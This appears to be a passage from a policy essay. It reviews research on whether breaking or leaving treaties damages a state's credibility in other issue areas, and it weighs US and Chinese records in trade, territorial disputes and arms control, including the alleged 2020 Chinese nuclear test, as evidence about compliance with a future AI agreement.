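Remaining members and outsiders both joined fewer treaties with the departing state, but the members' drop was larger by half a treaty each. Schmidt attributes only this difference to the exit, which is correct if both groups would have changed by the same amount had the state stayed. To make that more plausible, he compares each member with up to five outsiders that resembled it over the previous four years. He matches them on how many treaties they shared with the departing state, how much they traded with it, and their own power and level of democracy, among other things.

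### How much cooperation members withdrew

Schmidt found that in the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties with that state, relative to outsiders. The gap was 5.3 percent one year after the exit and 9.8 percent after four years. A typical treaty in the study had about 25 members, which together would have made 368 such ratifications over the seven years on their earlier trend. Schmidt's estimate implies that they made 29 fewer, or a little more than one per member, so the great majority of treaty-making with the departing state continued.

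The estimate also varies with the method and the cases. Simpler regressions on the same data give a reduction of only 2 to 3 percent. The effect was weak between about 1960 and 1980, and exits from treaties with fewer than 19 members had no statistically significant effect. Exits by major powers and exits from the founding charters of international organisations had larger effects, which Schmidt attributes to the publicity they attract. He leaves out bilateral agreements because the register often does not show which side ended them, so his data could not include an agreement such as Phase One.

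A government that stays out of a multilateral treaty to avoid the departing state also gives up cooperation with all the treaty's other parties. This may be one reason the response is small. A government could lose less by showing its displeasure in bilateral talks, where this measure would not detect it.

### What outsiders may have learned

Countries outside the treaty ratified about as many treaties with the departing state after the exit as before. Schmidt takes this as evidence against a reputational explanation. Withdrawals are public, so if an exit revealed that a state was unreliable, outsiders should have learned this too. He proposes instead that governments respond mainly to their own experience. The remaining members feel that the departing state has broken a shared commitment, and they also suffer materially when cooperation breaks down.

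Schmidt estimates that outsiders' behaviour rose by 0.8 percent over the six years after an exit, with a standard error of the same size. The estimate is fairly precise, since the usual margin of error runs from a fall of about 1 percent to a rise of a little over 2 percent. He cautions that this is a simple before-and-after comparison without a control group. Outsiders' lack of awareness of the exits does not seem to explain the result. If it did, the gap between members and outsiders should have been widest after exits from small, obscure treaties, but it was wider for large ones.

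Nearly all these exits, however, were lawful. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) observes that withdrawal clauses are widespread in treaties. A state that gives the required notice has complied with the treaty. The departing state violated the withdrawal terms in only 2 of the 222 cases. Britain gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees, and China gave none of the required six months' notice when it left the International Rice Commission. The data exclude cases in which a state stops obeying a treaty without formally withdrawing.

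Supporters of a single reputation for reliability could therefore accept Schmidt's result about outsiders and still expect a broken promise to do wider damage. A government that follows the exit rules may even reassure others that it takes its legal obligations seriously. Outsiders could also have shown less trust without ratifying fewer treaties, for example by insisting on stricter inspection or a longer notice period.

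The average for outsiders may also combine opposite reactions, with some governments becoming warier of the departing state and others seeing an opportunity. Henry similarly found that two allies can draw different conclusions from the same act. Schmidt's descriptive data show that cooperation fell slightly among outsiders too when major powers left. That fall is too small and too loosely measured to establish a reputational effect, but it makes the overall result a less certain guide to how outsiders would respond to an American or Chinese exit.

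The contrast with military disputes makes sense if other governments learn different things from a retreat than from a treaty exit. A retreat under threat suggests that the next challenger might also win something. Outsiders learn mainly from a lawful exit that the state no longer wants that particular treaty, which many may already have known. In both studies, the countries directly involved responded more strongly than the rest.

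### France leaves NATO's military structure

Schmidt also examines France's withdrawal from NATO's military structure in March 1966, which he classes as an exit from the alliance's agreement on the legal status of troops stationed in one another's countries. Charles de Gaulle had signalled the move for years, and NATO had begun preparing for it in 1965. President Lyndon Johnson told American diplomats to avoid recriminations and reprisals.

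American and West German officials were angry anyway. When de Gaulle told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that American troops must leave France, Rusk asked whether that included the ones buried there in military cemeteries. Ludwig Erhard, the West German chancellor, compared de Gaulle's conduct with Hitler's at the time of Munich. Governments outside the alliance reacted differently. Schmidt found no statement on the crisis by any Japanese official in two months of coverage in *The Japan Times*. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said that his government would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Moscow had good reason to welcome a split in NATO, so this offer is weak evidence of how reliable it thought France was.

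The allies' demands suggest that they had lost trust in France and wanted to punish it. In negotiations over French troops stationed in West Germany, American officials wanted safeguards to ensure that the troops would serve NATO's needs, which suggests that they no longer took French cooperation for granted. The Americans also pressed the Germans to take a hard line and to demand transit and overflight rights in France for the other allies. According to Schmidt, senior American and West German officials sought greater concessions to punish France. Both motives were present in the same talks, and a count of ratified treaties could not distinguish between them.

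By 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death, NATO members were again joining treaties with France at the old rate. Many allied officials had attributed French policy to his personality and expected to outlast him. But France may be an exception, because in Schmidt's full dataset, cooperation fell after exits by about the same amount whether or not the departing state later changed its leader.

### Spillover between groups of issue areas

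Schmidt presents what is, to his knowledge, the first statistical evidence that ending a commitment in one issue area reduces cooperation in others. He sorts treaties into two groups, and an effect "across" issue areas means an effect from one group to the other. He does not test each issue area against every other one. The first group combines economic and security treaties, because leaving either kind can harm the remaining members directly, by exposing them to tariffs or a military disadvantage. The second combines human rights and environmental treaties, because the harm from leaving them is more diffuse.

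| Treaty the state left | Number of exits | Later treaties in the same group | Later treaties in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic or security | 129 | Members joined fewer | Members joined fewer |
| Human rights or environmental | 112 | Members joined fewer | Weaker effect, possibly beginning before the exit |

Only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones, so the main evidence of spillover comes from economic exits. After a state left an economic treaty, its former partners joined fewer human rights and environmental treaties with it. Schmidt puts economic and security treaties in one group and does not separately measure spillover from trade to arms control. Nine exits would also be too few to show with confidence whether leaving a security treaty affects trade.

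Schmidt sorts the treaties by the UN's subject labels, which are also broad. Tourism, copyright and fishing all count as economic, while police cooperation and narcotics count as security. If a state left a fishing convention and its partners then stayed out of a marine wildlife agreement with it, this could appear in the data as spillover from economics to the environment. But the same fisheries officials might have handled both agreements.

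Many treaties also carry labels from both groups. When Schmidt excluded them, the number of exits fell from 129 to 77 in the economic and security group and from 112 to 60 in the human rights and environmental group. The effects across groups also weakened. Exits from economic and security treaties still seemed to reduce cooperation on human rights and the environment. The reverse effect is more doubtful, because his tests suggest that members may have begun to withdraw cooperation before the exit.

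Even the more robust effect does not show that governments expected the departing state to break its environmental promises. Staying out of an environmental treaty usually does little to protect a country from an unreliable partner, and it hardly punishes a state that already belongs. The effect may instead arise because officials who have fallen out cooperate less. This interpretation fits another of Schmidt's studies, *Treaty Withdrawal and the Development of International Law*, which finds that the remaining members reform a treaty more often after an exit, but that reforms become rarer in similar treaties with comparable memberships.

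### Investors, elections and returning members

Some outsiders do seem to respond when a state leaves an international organisation (IO). In their chapter *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) find that withdrawal is associated with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. States that leave are also less likely to win an elected seat on the UN Security Council, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret these losses as damage to reputation, meaning that others become less willing to trust the state's remaining commitments. The material losses from leaving economic organisations were limited on average.

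The risk ratings are the strongest part of this case against Schmidt, because the analysts who compile them were not party to the abandoned commitment. The Security Council result is harder to interpret because the whole General Assembly votes in these elections. A candidate could lose because its former partners turned against it while everyone else voted as before.

The same change may also cause a state both to leave an organization and to lose others' confidence. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that states that leave have often moved away from the policies other members prefer, and are frequently declining in power. Even if a state stayed, either change could worry investors or lose it votes.

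Schmidt used his treaty data to test whether members had already been drifting away from the departing state for years before it left. He treated each exit as if it had happened one to five years earlier and found no consistent fall in members' cooperation with that state after these false dates. This is good evidence against slow drift, but weaker evidence against a sudden change, such as a new government that leaves a treaty and quarrels with its partners on several other subjects in the same year.

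Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also offer some evidence on whether one exit predicts others by the same state. They count 488 departures from international organisations since 1914, about four-fifths of them voluntary and the rest suspensions. The vast majority were isolated cases in which a state had a specific complaint about one organisation.

When a state leaves several organisations, the exits can have an obvious common cause. After an austerity budget in the early 2010s, Canada left the UN's tourism organisation, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Exhibitions Bureau to save money. Its membership fees would have been a better guide to what it would leave next than a general estimate of its reliability. Downs and Jones's account would predict this, since the three commitments became burdensome for the same reason.

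About half of the states that withdraw from an international organisation later return to it. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and came back in 1977. Many exits are attempts to bargain for reform, and by one calculation states carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. Partners who understand this may treat an exit as a negotiating move rather than a sign that the state takes its promises lightly.

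### Broken alliances and unpaid debts

Alliance research deals with breaches more directly, because a state that deserts an ally in war has broken its word. Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) links governments' records as allies to their later success in forming alliances. According to Schmidt, Mark Crescenzi and his co-authors argued in 2012 that governments pay most attention to how a prospective ally has treated countries whose foreign policies resemble their own. If they are right, outsiders learn from a breach, but some learn much more than others. These studies examine how alliance records affect later alliances, so they do not show whether a broken alliance makes a state's trade promises less credible.

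Research on sovereign debt compares two issue areas, debt and trade. In *One Reason Countries Pay Their Debts* (2005), the economist Andrew Rose studied governments that had renegotiated their debts to other governments, which he used as a sign of default. Trade between a debtor and its creditors fell by about 8 percent a year for around 15 years.

Rose suggested two possible reasons for the fall in trade. Creditor governments might restrict trade to deter defaults, which would be a linkage penalty. Or the short-term credit that importers and exporters rely on might become scarce because lenders no longer trust borrowers in that country. That loss of trust would concern repayment, even though it reduced trade. The shortage of foreign currency that led to the default could also have cut the country's imports directly. All three explanations could hold even if nobody expected a government that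 defaulted on its loans to break its trade agreements.

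## What survey experiments find about judgements across issue areas

Rose could not tell whether trade fell after a default because lenders had lost trust or because the debtor had run out of foreign currency. Researchers avoid this problem in survey experiments by inventing the breach. They give randomly chosen groups the same account of a state, except that one group reads that the state kept an agreement and another reads that the state broke it. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the breach must be the reason. However, respondents judge a few sentences about an imaginary event, and their answers have no consequences. Like the studies of how governments respond, experiments cannot show whether anyone's judgement is correct.

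### A broken promise about prisoners of war

In 2019, Matthew Kim published the closest experimental test of spillover between treaties. In October 2016, he had 1,098 Americans read that South Korea, an American ally, had promised in a security treaty not to mistreat prisoners of war. One group read that independent monitors had found violations in South Korea's treatment of captured North Korean special forces. Another read that South Korea had kept the treaty faithfully. Both groups then read that the United States was considering a new agreement to protect historical artifacts in wartime and rated how likely South Korea was to keep it.

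The breach lowered Americans' expectation of compliance with the artifacts treaty by 23.3 percentage points. Respondents chose one of seven answers, which Kim converted to a percentage scale. The effect is large for two promises that have little in common except that both concern war. It is also the most secure result in the experiment, because both groups judged the same new treaty.

To see how far the distrust spread, Kim told additional groups about the breach, then asked some to judge a new agreement on prisoners of war and others to judge an agreement not to impose tariffs on certain American exports.

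| New treaty, after the breach on prisoners | Americans' expectation that South Korea would comply |
|---|---|
| Prisoners of war | Lowest |
| Wartime artifacts | 4.7 points higher than for prisoners |
| Tariffs | 10.0 points higher than for artifacts |

Kim concludes that a breach does less damage the further the new treaty is from the old one. The difficulty is that no group judged the tariff treaty after reading that South Korea had complied. Americans may simply have thought that tariff promises are easier to keep. After the breach, their expectation for tariffs was 13.3 points below what it was for artifacts after compliance. How much of this was damage from the breach depends on a number that Kim did not measure:

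| Expectation for tariffs if South Korea had kept the first treaty (assumed) | Damage the breach did to the tariff promise |
|---|---|
| 10 points higher than for artifacts | 23.3 points, as much as for artifacts |
| The same as for artifacts | 13.3 points |
| 13.3 points lower than for artifacts | None |

The results are therefore consistent with full, partial or no spillover to trade. The same problem affects the smaller gap between prisoners and artifacts.

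Kim tried to fill this gap by asking respondents to explain their answers. Americans who judged a more distant treaty were more likely to say that the issues were separate, and one wrote that "the treatment of North Korean POWs is unrelated". This supports his interpretation, but the survey had already suggested this idea to respondents by describing trade as a "separate area" and stating that the new agreement did not deal with prisoners or war. The artifacts and tariff versions also said that the monitors had a record of detecting violations, while the version about a new prisoners treaty did not, so some of the extra confidence may have been confidence in the monitors.

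### What South Koreans thought Americans would believe

Kim calls the Americans' judgements first-order beliefs, meaning what observers think a state will do. He also measured second-order beliefs, which are what the state's own people think those observers believe. In November 2016 he gave 1,000 South Koreans a translation of the same story and asked how likely Americans would be to believe that South Korea would keep the new agreement.

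South Koreans expected the breach to reduce American trust over artifacts too, by 12.6 points. Kim warns against comparing this with the 23.3 points for Americans, because translation alone could explain a difference in size, so he compares the patterns within each country instead. South Koreans expected Americans to be 5.9 points more trusting about artifacts than about prisoners, but expected no further recovery for tariffs, where the 1.7-point difference from artifacts was not statistically significant.

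So South Koreans seem to have expected their country's reputation to suffer more widely than it did. This partly matches Tang's "cult of reputation", but the Americans took South Korea's past conduct into account, which his theory does not allow for.

Another possible explanation is the timing of the two surveys. The Americans answered before Donald Trump won the presidential election on 8 November 2016, and the South Koreans answered in the weeks after it. Trump had complained during the campaign that the United States got "practically nothing" for protecting South Korea, and South Koreans were debating their trade agreement with the United States. They may have expected Americans to be suspicious about tariffs regardless of what had happened to any prisoners. Kim suggests a cleaner design in which people in one country answer both kinds of question.

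If the mismatch is real, a government's fear that a breach will damage its credibility in every issue area is poor evidence that others will judge it that way. The fear could still improve compliance, because citizens who expect a breach to harm their country in other issue areas may press their government to keep its word.

Americans may also have been lenient because South Korea is an ally. Kim suggests that they blamed special circumstances for its lapse so that they could keep their good opinion of the country. Blandford expected that people would not excuse rivals in this way. If both are right, distrust would spread further after a breach by an adversary than Kim's experiment indicates. Kim proposes repeating the study with a less friendly state.

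### Similar costs

Kim varied the subject of the new treaty, but observers may care less about the subject than about the burden of keeping a promise. His treaties on prisoners and artifacts both require an army to give up possible advantages in war, while the tariff treaty requires something quite different of a government. The subject and the burden therefore changed together in his experiment.

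*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2023) examines when a leader's conduct at home changes what foreigners expect in an international crisis, focusing on the cost of that conduct. In 1981, for example, Ronald Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, and a congressional aide reported that Soviet officials were impressed. The paper is about resolve, but its reasoning could also apply to reliability.

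Their first condition is that the costs be similar, much as Downs and Jones look for agreements that become burdensome for the same reason. The model for this condition assumes that, with probability α, a leader's cost of standing firm at home equals the cost of fighting abroad, and that the two are otherwise unrelated. Leaving bluffing aside, an observer should make only a fraction α of the adjustment that identical costs would justify. Suppose the observer thinks a leader has a 50 percent chance of fighting, and would raise this to 80 percent if the costs were certainly the same. If α is 0.2, the observer should raise the estimate only to 56 percent.

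The second condition is salience, or how much the leader cares about the domestic choice compared with foreign policy. A weak leader has a reason to stand firm in a minor dispute, since looking tough may deter later challengers. A leader who is struggling to stay in power has less attention for appearances, so his choice is better evidence of what he is like. If a choice falls below a minimum on either condition, observers learn nothing from it.

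In June 2021, Goldfien and colleagues asked 1,878 people to each rate five possible leaders of "Arcadia", an invented autocracy in a naval dispute with the United States. They randomly varied five past choices in the leaders' profiles so they could separate the effect of each choice from the others.

| What the leader had done | Rise in the share who thought the leader likely to use force |
|---|---|
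| Fought in an earlier international crisis instead of conceding | 26 points |
| Had police repress protests, killing 2,000 people, instead of standing down | 24 points |
| Taken power by killing the previous leader instead of by appointment | 11 points |
| Refused to compromise on health reform | 7 points |
| Gone ahead with a speech at a university during a scandal | About 2 points |

The order is roughly what the two conditions predict, and repression had almost as large an effect as a previous crisis. Using an invented country probably exaggerates such effects, because respondents know nothing else about it. In a repeat of the study in January 2022, with 486 people and a future Chinese leader, repression had only about two-thirds of the effect of a past crisis, and the speech had no detectable effect.

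The second study also tried to isolate similarity. After a terrorist attack, the leader either ordered a lawful police campaign or had a village burned down. Both actions respond to the same highly salient event, but burning a village is more like war, and it raised expectations of force more than the police campaign did. It is also much more immoral. Goldfien and colleagues accept that respondents may have inferred that the leader lacked ethics, in which case they were judging the leader's general character rather than comparing the difficulty of one action with that of another. Treaties could better separate difficulty from morality, since one promise can be harder to keep than another without being any more moral.

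### Denials and excuses

In Kim's story South Korea did not reply to the monitors, but real governments usually dispute the charge. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt 2025) tested how much this helps them. In September 2024 about 2,800 Americans read two stories, one saying that an unnamed country might have invaded a neighbour and one saying that a country might have imprisoned members of its opposition. The accused government either declined to comment or gave one of three replies. In the invasion story it denied involvement and blamed separatists, claimed self-defence against countries harbouring terrorists, or dismissed the rules on the use of force as obsolete. Some respondents also read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body.

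| The government's reply | Effect on willingness to punish, compared with no comment | Effect once the UN had rebutted it |
|---|---|---|
| Denied the facts | −0.16 | None |
| Pleaded special circumstances | −0.28 | Smaller, but still a reduction |
| Attacked the rule | Not statistically significant | Not statistically significant |

The scale combines support for condemnation, sanctions, expulsion from the UN Human Rights Council and aid to the victims. A reduction of 0.16 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the effects are modest. But Morse and Pratt also varied the accused country's compliance record, and the plea of special circumstances, a one-sentence explanation that respondents could not check, had an effect about 50 percent larger than the record did.

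If anything, this comparison probably overstates how much a country's record matters, because the record always concerned the same kind of conduct as the accusation. A country accused of invasion had a history either of aggression or of settling its disputes peacefully. A history of broken trade agreements would presumably have counted for less.

The outcome measured here is punishment, which can change while expectations of future behaviour stay the same. Denials reduced punishment by making people less certain that the government was responsible. Pleas of special circumstances reduced outrage without changing that certainty. A respondent persuaded by such a plea may have thought the act more forgivable but no less likely to happen again.

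An earlier experiment did measure expectations of future violations, although its respondents were judging their own government. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, told 2,529 Americans that a future American government had broken an agreement on torture, trade or chemical weapons. When the government offered no response, over 60 percent thought it likely to violate international law in future. When it apologised or promised to follow the rules more closely, the share fell to 45 percent. Blaming and firing a junior official also lowered the share, but by less.

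Some respondents instead read that the government had put American interests first or had rejected the international body's authority. They became more inclined to expect violations, but also to believe that the government looked after its citizens. The government's statements after the breach had much the same effects whether the breach concerned torture, trade or chemical weapons.

A defiant response to a breach is therefore hard to interpret, because the leader may mean it or may want to please supporters who place little value on international law. In the same survey, respondents with hawkish views on foreign policy gave a government less credit for being law-abiding when deciding how to vote. Foreign observers who know this might discount the defiance, but the experiment cannot show whether they would because all the participants were American.

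### Officials and ordinary citizens

Diplomats might judge a partner's record differently from ordinary citizens, who do not negotiate treaties. To check, Morse and Pratt sent messages to about 22,000 people who listed jobs in foreign or defence ministries on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. About 440 took part, and 285 gave usable answers, more than half of them American officials. They responded much as the public had. Denials and pleas of special circumstances both reduced their willingness to punish, and the UN could cancel out only the effect of the denials.

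A 2022 study by Joshua Kertzer also found little difference between elites and the public. Goldfien and colleagues report that across 48 pairs of experiments, 88 percent of the 162 effects were statistically indistinguishable between the two groups. They cite earlier work by Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo with a similar result. Morse and Pratt note that the same three scholars found in 2021 that citizens judge resolve by a country's capabilities, its stakes, its signals and its past actions. Citizens therefore consider a country's record, which Press thinks leaders ignore, as well as the power and interests he emphasises.

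A study may describe results as "indistinguishable" only because it had too few officials to detect a difference. Pleas of special circumstances reduced willingness to punish by 0.64, or three-quarters of a standard deviation, among officials from the Global North, but had no significant effect among those from the Global South. The gap between the two groups is large, but with 285 people it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.14).

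Kertzer also found that elites and the public differed most in experiments that asked each group to assess the other's behaviour or beliefs. Kim similarly asked South Koreans to guess what Americans would think, so his results from Americans are a somewhat better guide to how officials would answer than his results from South Koreans.

In practice, officials and citizens differ most in what they know about the government they are judging. Officials often have intelligence reports, legal advice and years of correspondence with that government, so they may know why a breach occurred. An experiment gives everyone the same short paragraph. Even a perfect match between the groups' answers would show only that they reason alike from the same information, but in a real negotiation they would rarely have the same information.

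Members of the public also disagree about what a good reputation is. Ryan Brutger and Joshua Kertzer argue in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018) that citizens care about reputation, but fall back on their general views of foreign affairs when different kinds of reputation conflict. One person may see firmness in a breach that another finds dishonourable. An average effect such as Kim's 23.3 points can hide such disagreement.

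### After the fall of Kabul

When the United States left Afghanistan in August 2021 and the Taliban took Kabul, some commentators predicted that allies and rivals would doubt American promises everywhere. Others thought the situation was too unusual to affect commitments elsewhere, or expected allies in other regions to welcome the attention the United States could now give them.

The surveys give little support to the first prediction. In one experiment with members of the public in two countries, a message about the withdrawal had no significant effect on confidence that the United States would give South Korea military support. If anything, confidence rose slightly. *Inconsequential setback* (2024) examines how the withdrawal affected Chinese assessments of American credibility, and its subtitle calls the impact "elusive". These results resemble what Hopf found about Soviet leaders after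 Vietnam and what Myrick and Wang found about Chinese attitudes to Taiwan.

However, respondents already knew about Kabul. If their trust had fallen in August 2021, it would already have been lower when they took the survey, and a reminder might not have reduced it further. A null result from such an experiment is therefore weaker evidence than a null result from one about an invented event.

The withdrawal was also not a clear breach of a promise. In February 2020 the United States had signed an agreement with the Taliban to remove its forces, and it left some months after the agreed date. Observers could fault its loyalty to the Afghan government or its willingness to keep fighting, so an ally that reacted little to the withdrawal might still react strongly to a broken treaty.

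American exits from treaties raise a separate question, because a lawful exit breaks no promise. Neither Kim nor Morse and Pratt asked respondents to judge one. An experiment testing whether lawful exit reduces trust on other subjects would need three groups of respondents. One group would read about a state that left a treaty with notice, another about a state that stayed and complied, and the third about a state that stopped complying without leaving. All three groups would then say how far they trusted the state to comply with the same unrelated treaty.

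## What trade, territorial and arms control records say about an AI commitment

Experimenters can invent a state's compliance record, but negotiators of an AI agreement will have to judge the actual records of the United States and China. Each government has broken promises, or been accused of breaking them, on trade, territory and arms control. Some of these cases resemble the choices an AI agreement would present much more closely than others do.

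### Five questions

The first two questions come from Downs and Jones's conditions about shared burdens and relative value. One is whether the cause of the old breach would also push the state to break an AI agreement. The other is whether the state valued the old promise as much as it would value an AI agreement. Three more questions concern how well the record applies to an AI agreement. The first is whether the same officials would decide whether to comply, in which case a breach is more likely to reflect something that lasts. The second is whether outsiders could see breaches when they happened, in which case the record is probably complete. The third is whether the partner is the same, in which case its power to retaliate is probably similar.

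| Record | Same pressures? | Valued as much? | Same officials? | Breaches visible? | Same partner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Phase One purchases | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| US: WTO rulings | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| China: Spratly Islands statement | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US: statement on arms for Taiwan | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China: nuclear testing | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
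| China: biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| China: missile exports | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| US: exits from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| US: exit from the Iran nuclear deal | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| US: destruction of chemical weapons | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

A "yes" in any column makes a breach more informative, but adding up the grades would be a mistake, because a breach is almost no evidence about AI if the pressures behind it have nothing in common with those on an AI agreement, however visible it was and whoever ordered it. The second column is the most speculative, because neither government has signed an agreement to limit AI and nobody knows how much either would value one. The grades are based on the assumption that each would value it highly, since a government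 that wanted little from it would have no reason to admit inspectors.

### Trade

China bought only 57 percent of the American goods and services it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021. Trade statistics clearly show that China broke this promise to the United States, but the promise was rather different from a limit on AI. The pandemic and China's search for other suppliers contributed to the shortfall, and neither would give it a reason to break an AI limit. Beijing would also value a limit on its main rival in AI much more than a purchase target. The top leadership presumably approved the trade deal and would have to approve an AI agreement, but the buyers and trade officials who carried out the deal would have little to do with the agreement.

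Phase One also included promises on intellectual property and technology transfer, which are closer to AI. The American investigation of October 2025 covers these promises too, according to the National Law Review's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026). One American complaint is that an April 2025 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecutors requires proof of actual losses or illegal gains before the theft of a trade secret counts as a crime. The United States, the other party to the deal, alleges that China amended its laws and then enforced them weakly. If that is true, it would be a reason to worry about AI rules that depend on Chinese courts and regulators.

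The United States has refused to comply with some WTO rulings. In a case brought by China, a panel found in December 2022 that American tariffs on steel and aluminium broke trade rules. Washington rejected the ruling and appealed to a body that could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges.

Steel producers wanted the tariffs, so domestic economic pressure explains part of this. But the American government also argued that no WTO panel may review what it considers necessary for its national security. It could make the same argument about AI, where more would be at stake. For this reason, the American trade record is rated "partly" for pressures, while the Chinese purchases are rated "no". Not every American default involved this argument. After losing a case over cotton subsidies, the United States paid Brazil about $147 million a year for a time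 instead of ending the subsidies, which looks like ordinary farm politics.

WTO rulings and American responses to them are public, but the record's other grades are middling or low. A single ruling on steel does not matter a great deal to Washington, though access to the WTO as a whole may. The president, who imposed the metal tariffs, would also decide on AI, but Congress controls farm subsidies. China was one of several complainants.

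### Territory

In September 2015 Xi Jinping said at the White House, alongside Barack Obama, that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where China was building on reefs. By 2018 American officials had reported Chinese anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of the outposts. China replied that the islands were its territory, that the facilities were defensive, and that American naval patrols were what militarised the area.

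Few people outside China accept that the missiles are consistent with Xi's statement. Still, Xi stated an intention without defining "militarise", and he received nothing specific in return. If China broke the assurance, it lost some goodwill in Washington and gained bases in waters it regards as its own. An AI agreement would have written limits, and China would lose American restraint if it cheated. The Spratly statement is therefore weak evidence about AI under the condition about relative value.

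The pressures partly overlap. China wanted a military advantage over its neighbours and the United States, and an advanced AI system might offer one. But Chinese leaders have told their public for decades that they will not compromise on sovereignty over the islands, and AI has no comparable history. The remaining grades are high because Xi still makes the decisions, satellites photographed the construction, and Xi gave the assurance to an American president.

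In a similar episode, the United States told China in a 1982 joint communiqué that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. More than four decades later, it still sells arms to Taiwan. In early 2026, a dispute over a $20 billion arms package threatened to derail a visit by Trump to Xi, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). American officials have long maintained that the reduction depended on China's peaceful conduct towards the island, while Chinese officials regard the sales as a broken promise.

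This deserves the same grades as the Spratly statement. The United States also described an intention, relied on a condition that the other side disputes, and put a security interest ahead of the assurance. Presidents still approve the sales, which are public, and the other party was China.

Both episodes are therefore poor guides to compliance with a detailed AI treaty, but better guides to compliance with informal AI assurances, which would also have vague terms and no consequences for breaking them. Scott Bessent says that two leaders have agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written text exists. The Spratly and Taiwan statements are fairly close precedents for that kind of assurance.

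### China's arms control record

Arms control is the closest match to an AI commitment because both require rivals to give up a military advantage and risk the other side cheating. The most detailed public list of complaints against China is the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), an annual report required by American law. A "violation" in the report means that the United States has determined that a state broke a binding agreement, while a "concern" means that the facts or the law remain too uncertain to determine this. The judgements rely partly on secret intelligence, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence.

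The most serious accusation came after the April 2025 edition. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. The treaty cannot enter into force until nine more countries ratify it (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Both governments say they are observing a testing moratorium in the meantime. The 2025 edition contained nothing new about China's moratorium and repeated a general concern about secrecy. Then, on 6 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

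Seismologists confirm only that something small happened that day:

| Who | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| US State Department | A magnitude 2.75 event near the Lop Nur site was a probable explosion and not typical of mining |
| The test ban treaty's monitoring organisation | It detected two very small events 12 seconds apart and could not determine their cause |
| NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation | The signal could fit an explosion or an earthquake, so it could neither confirm nor refute a test |
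| Chinese government | The accusation is groundless and a pretext for American testing |

Hansler and Atwood's *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (2026) reported that the monitoring organisation at first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. According to the Arms Control Association, the two events the monitoring organisation later described were more than 100 kilometres from the old test site. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the American claim by mid-February.

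A state could hide a small test, however. DiNanno said that China had used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Liang cites an American scientific study that estimated that decoupling in rock reduces an explosion's apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion of 400 tons would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons, while the global network is reliable only down to about 500 tons. Seismologists can detect much smaller explosions at a site where they have recordings of earlier tests for comparison, but proving what caused a tremor is harder than detecting it.

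Each side's conduct gives some reason for suspicion. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis", and that an American official said in February 2026 that the country was ready to match the alleged explosions. The accusation was therefore useful to the people making it. But American officials also say that China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada, according to *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Later in the year, an unnamed source said that Chinese officials had been the first to suggest reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, a CNN story republished by Scripps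 News.

If the test took place, it would be the closest match in the table. China would have secretly sought a military advantage while publicly supporting the restraint, and with reason to think others could not prove anything. A government tempted to run a forbidden AI training project would be in much the same position. Xi was in power in 2020 and still is. The value grade is only "partly" because the test ban is not in force, and China may value it less than an agreement that limited American AI. The partner grade is also "partly" because China made the promise to the world in general.

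A partner should give an allegation only part of the weight of a proven breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American official would put the chance of secret Chinese cheating on AI at 20 percent if the alleged 2020 test never happened and at 35 percent if it did. If the official thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it happened, the estimate should be 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 20, or 26 percent. Treating the test as an established fact would overstate the risk by nine percentage points.

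The United States says it has conducted no nuclear explosions since 1992, but it has now openly threatened to resume them. An announced American test would go against a treaty that the United States, too, has signed. Such a test would be evidence that Washington abandons restraints when it thinks a rival has cheated, but not that it cheats in secret.

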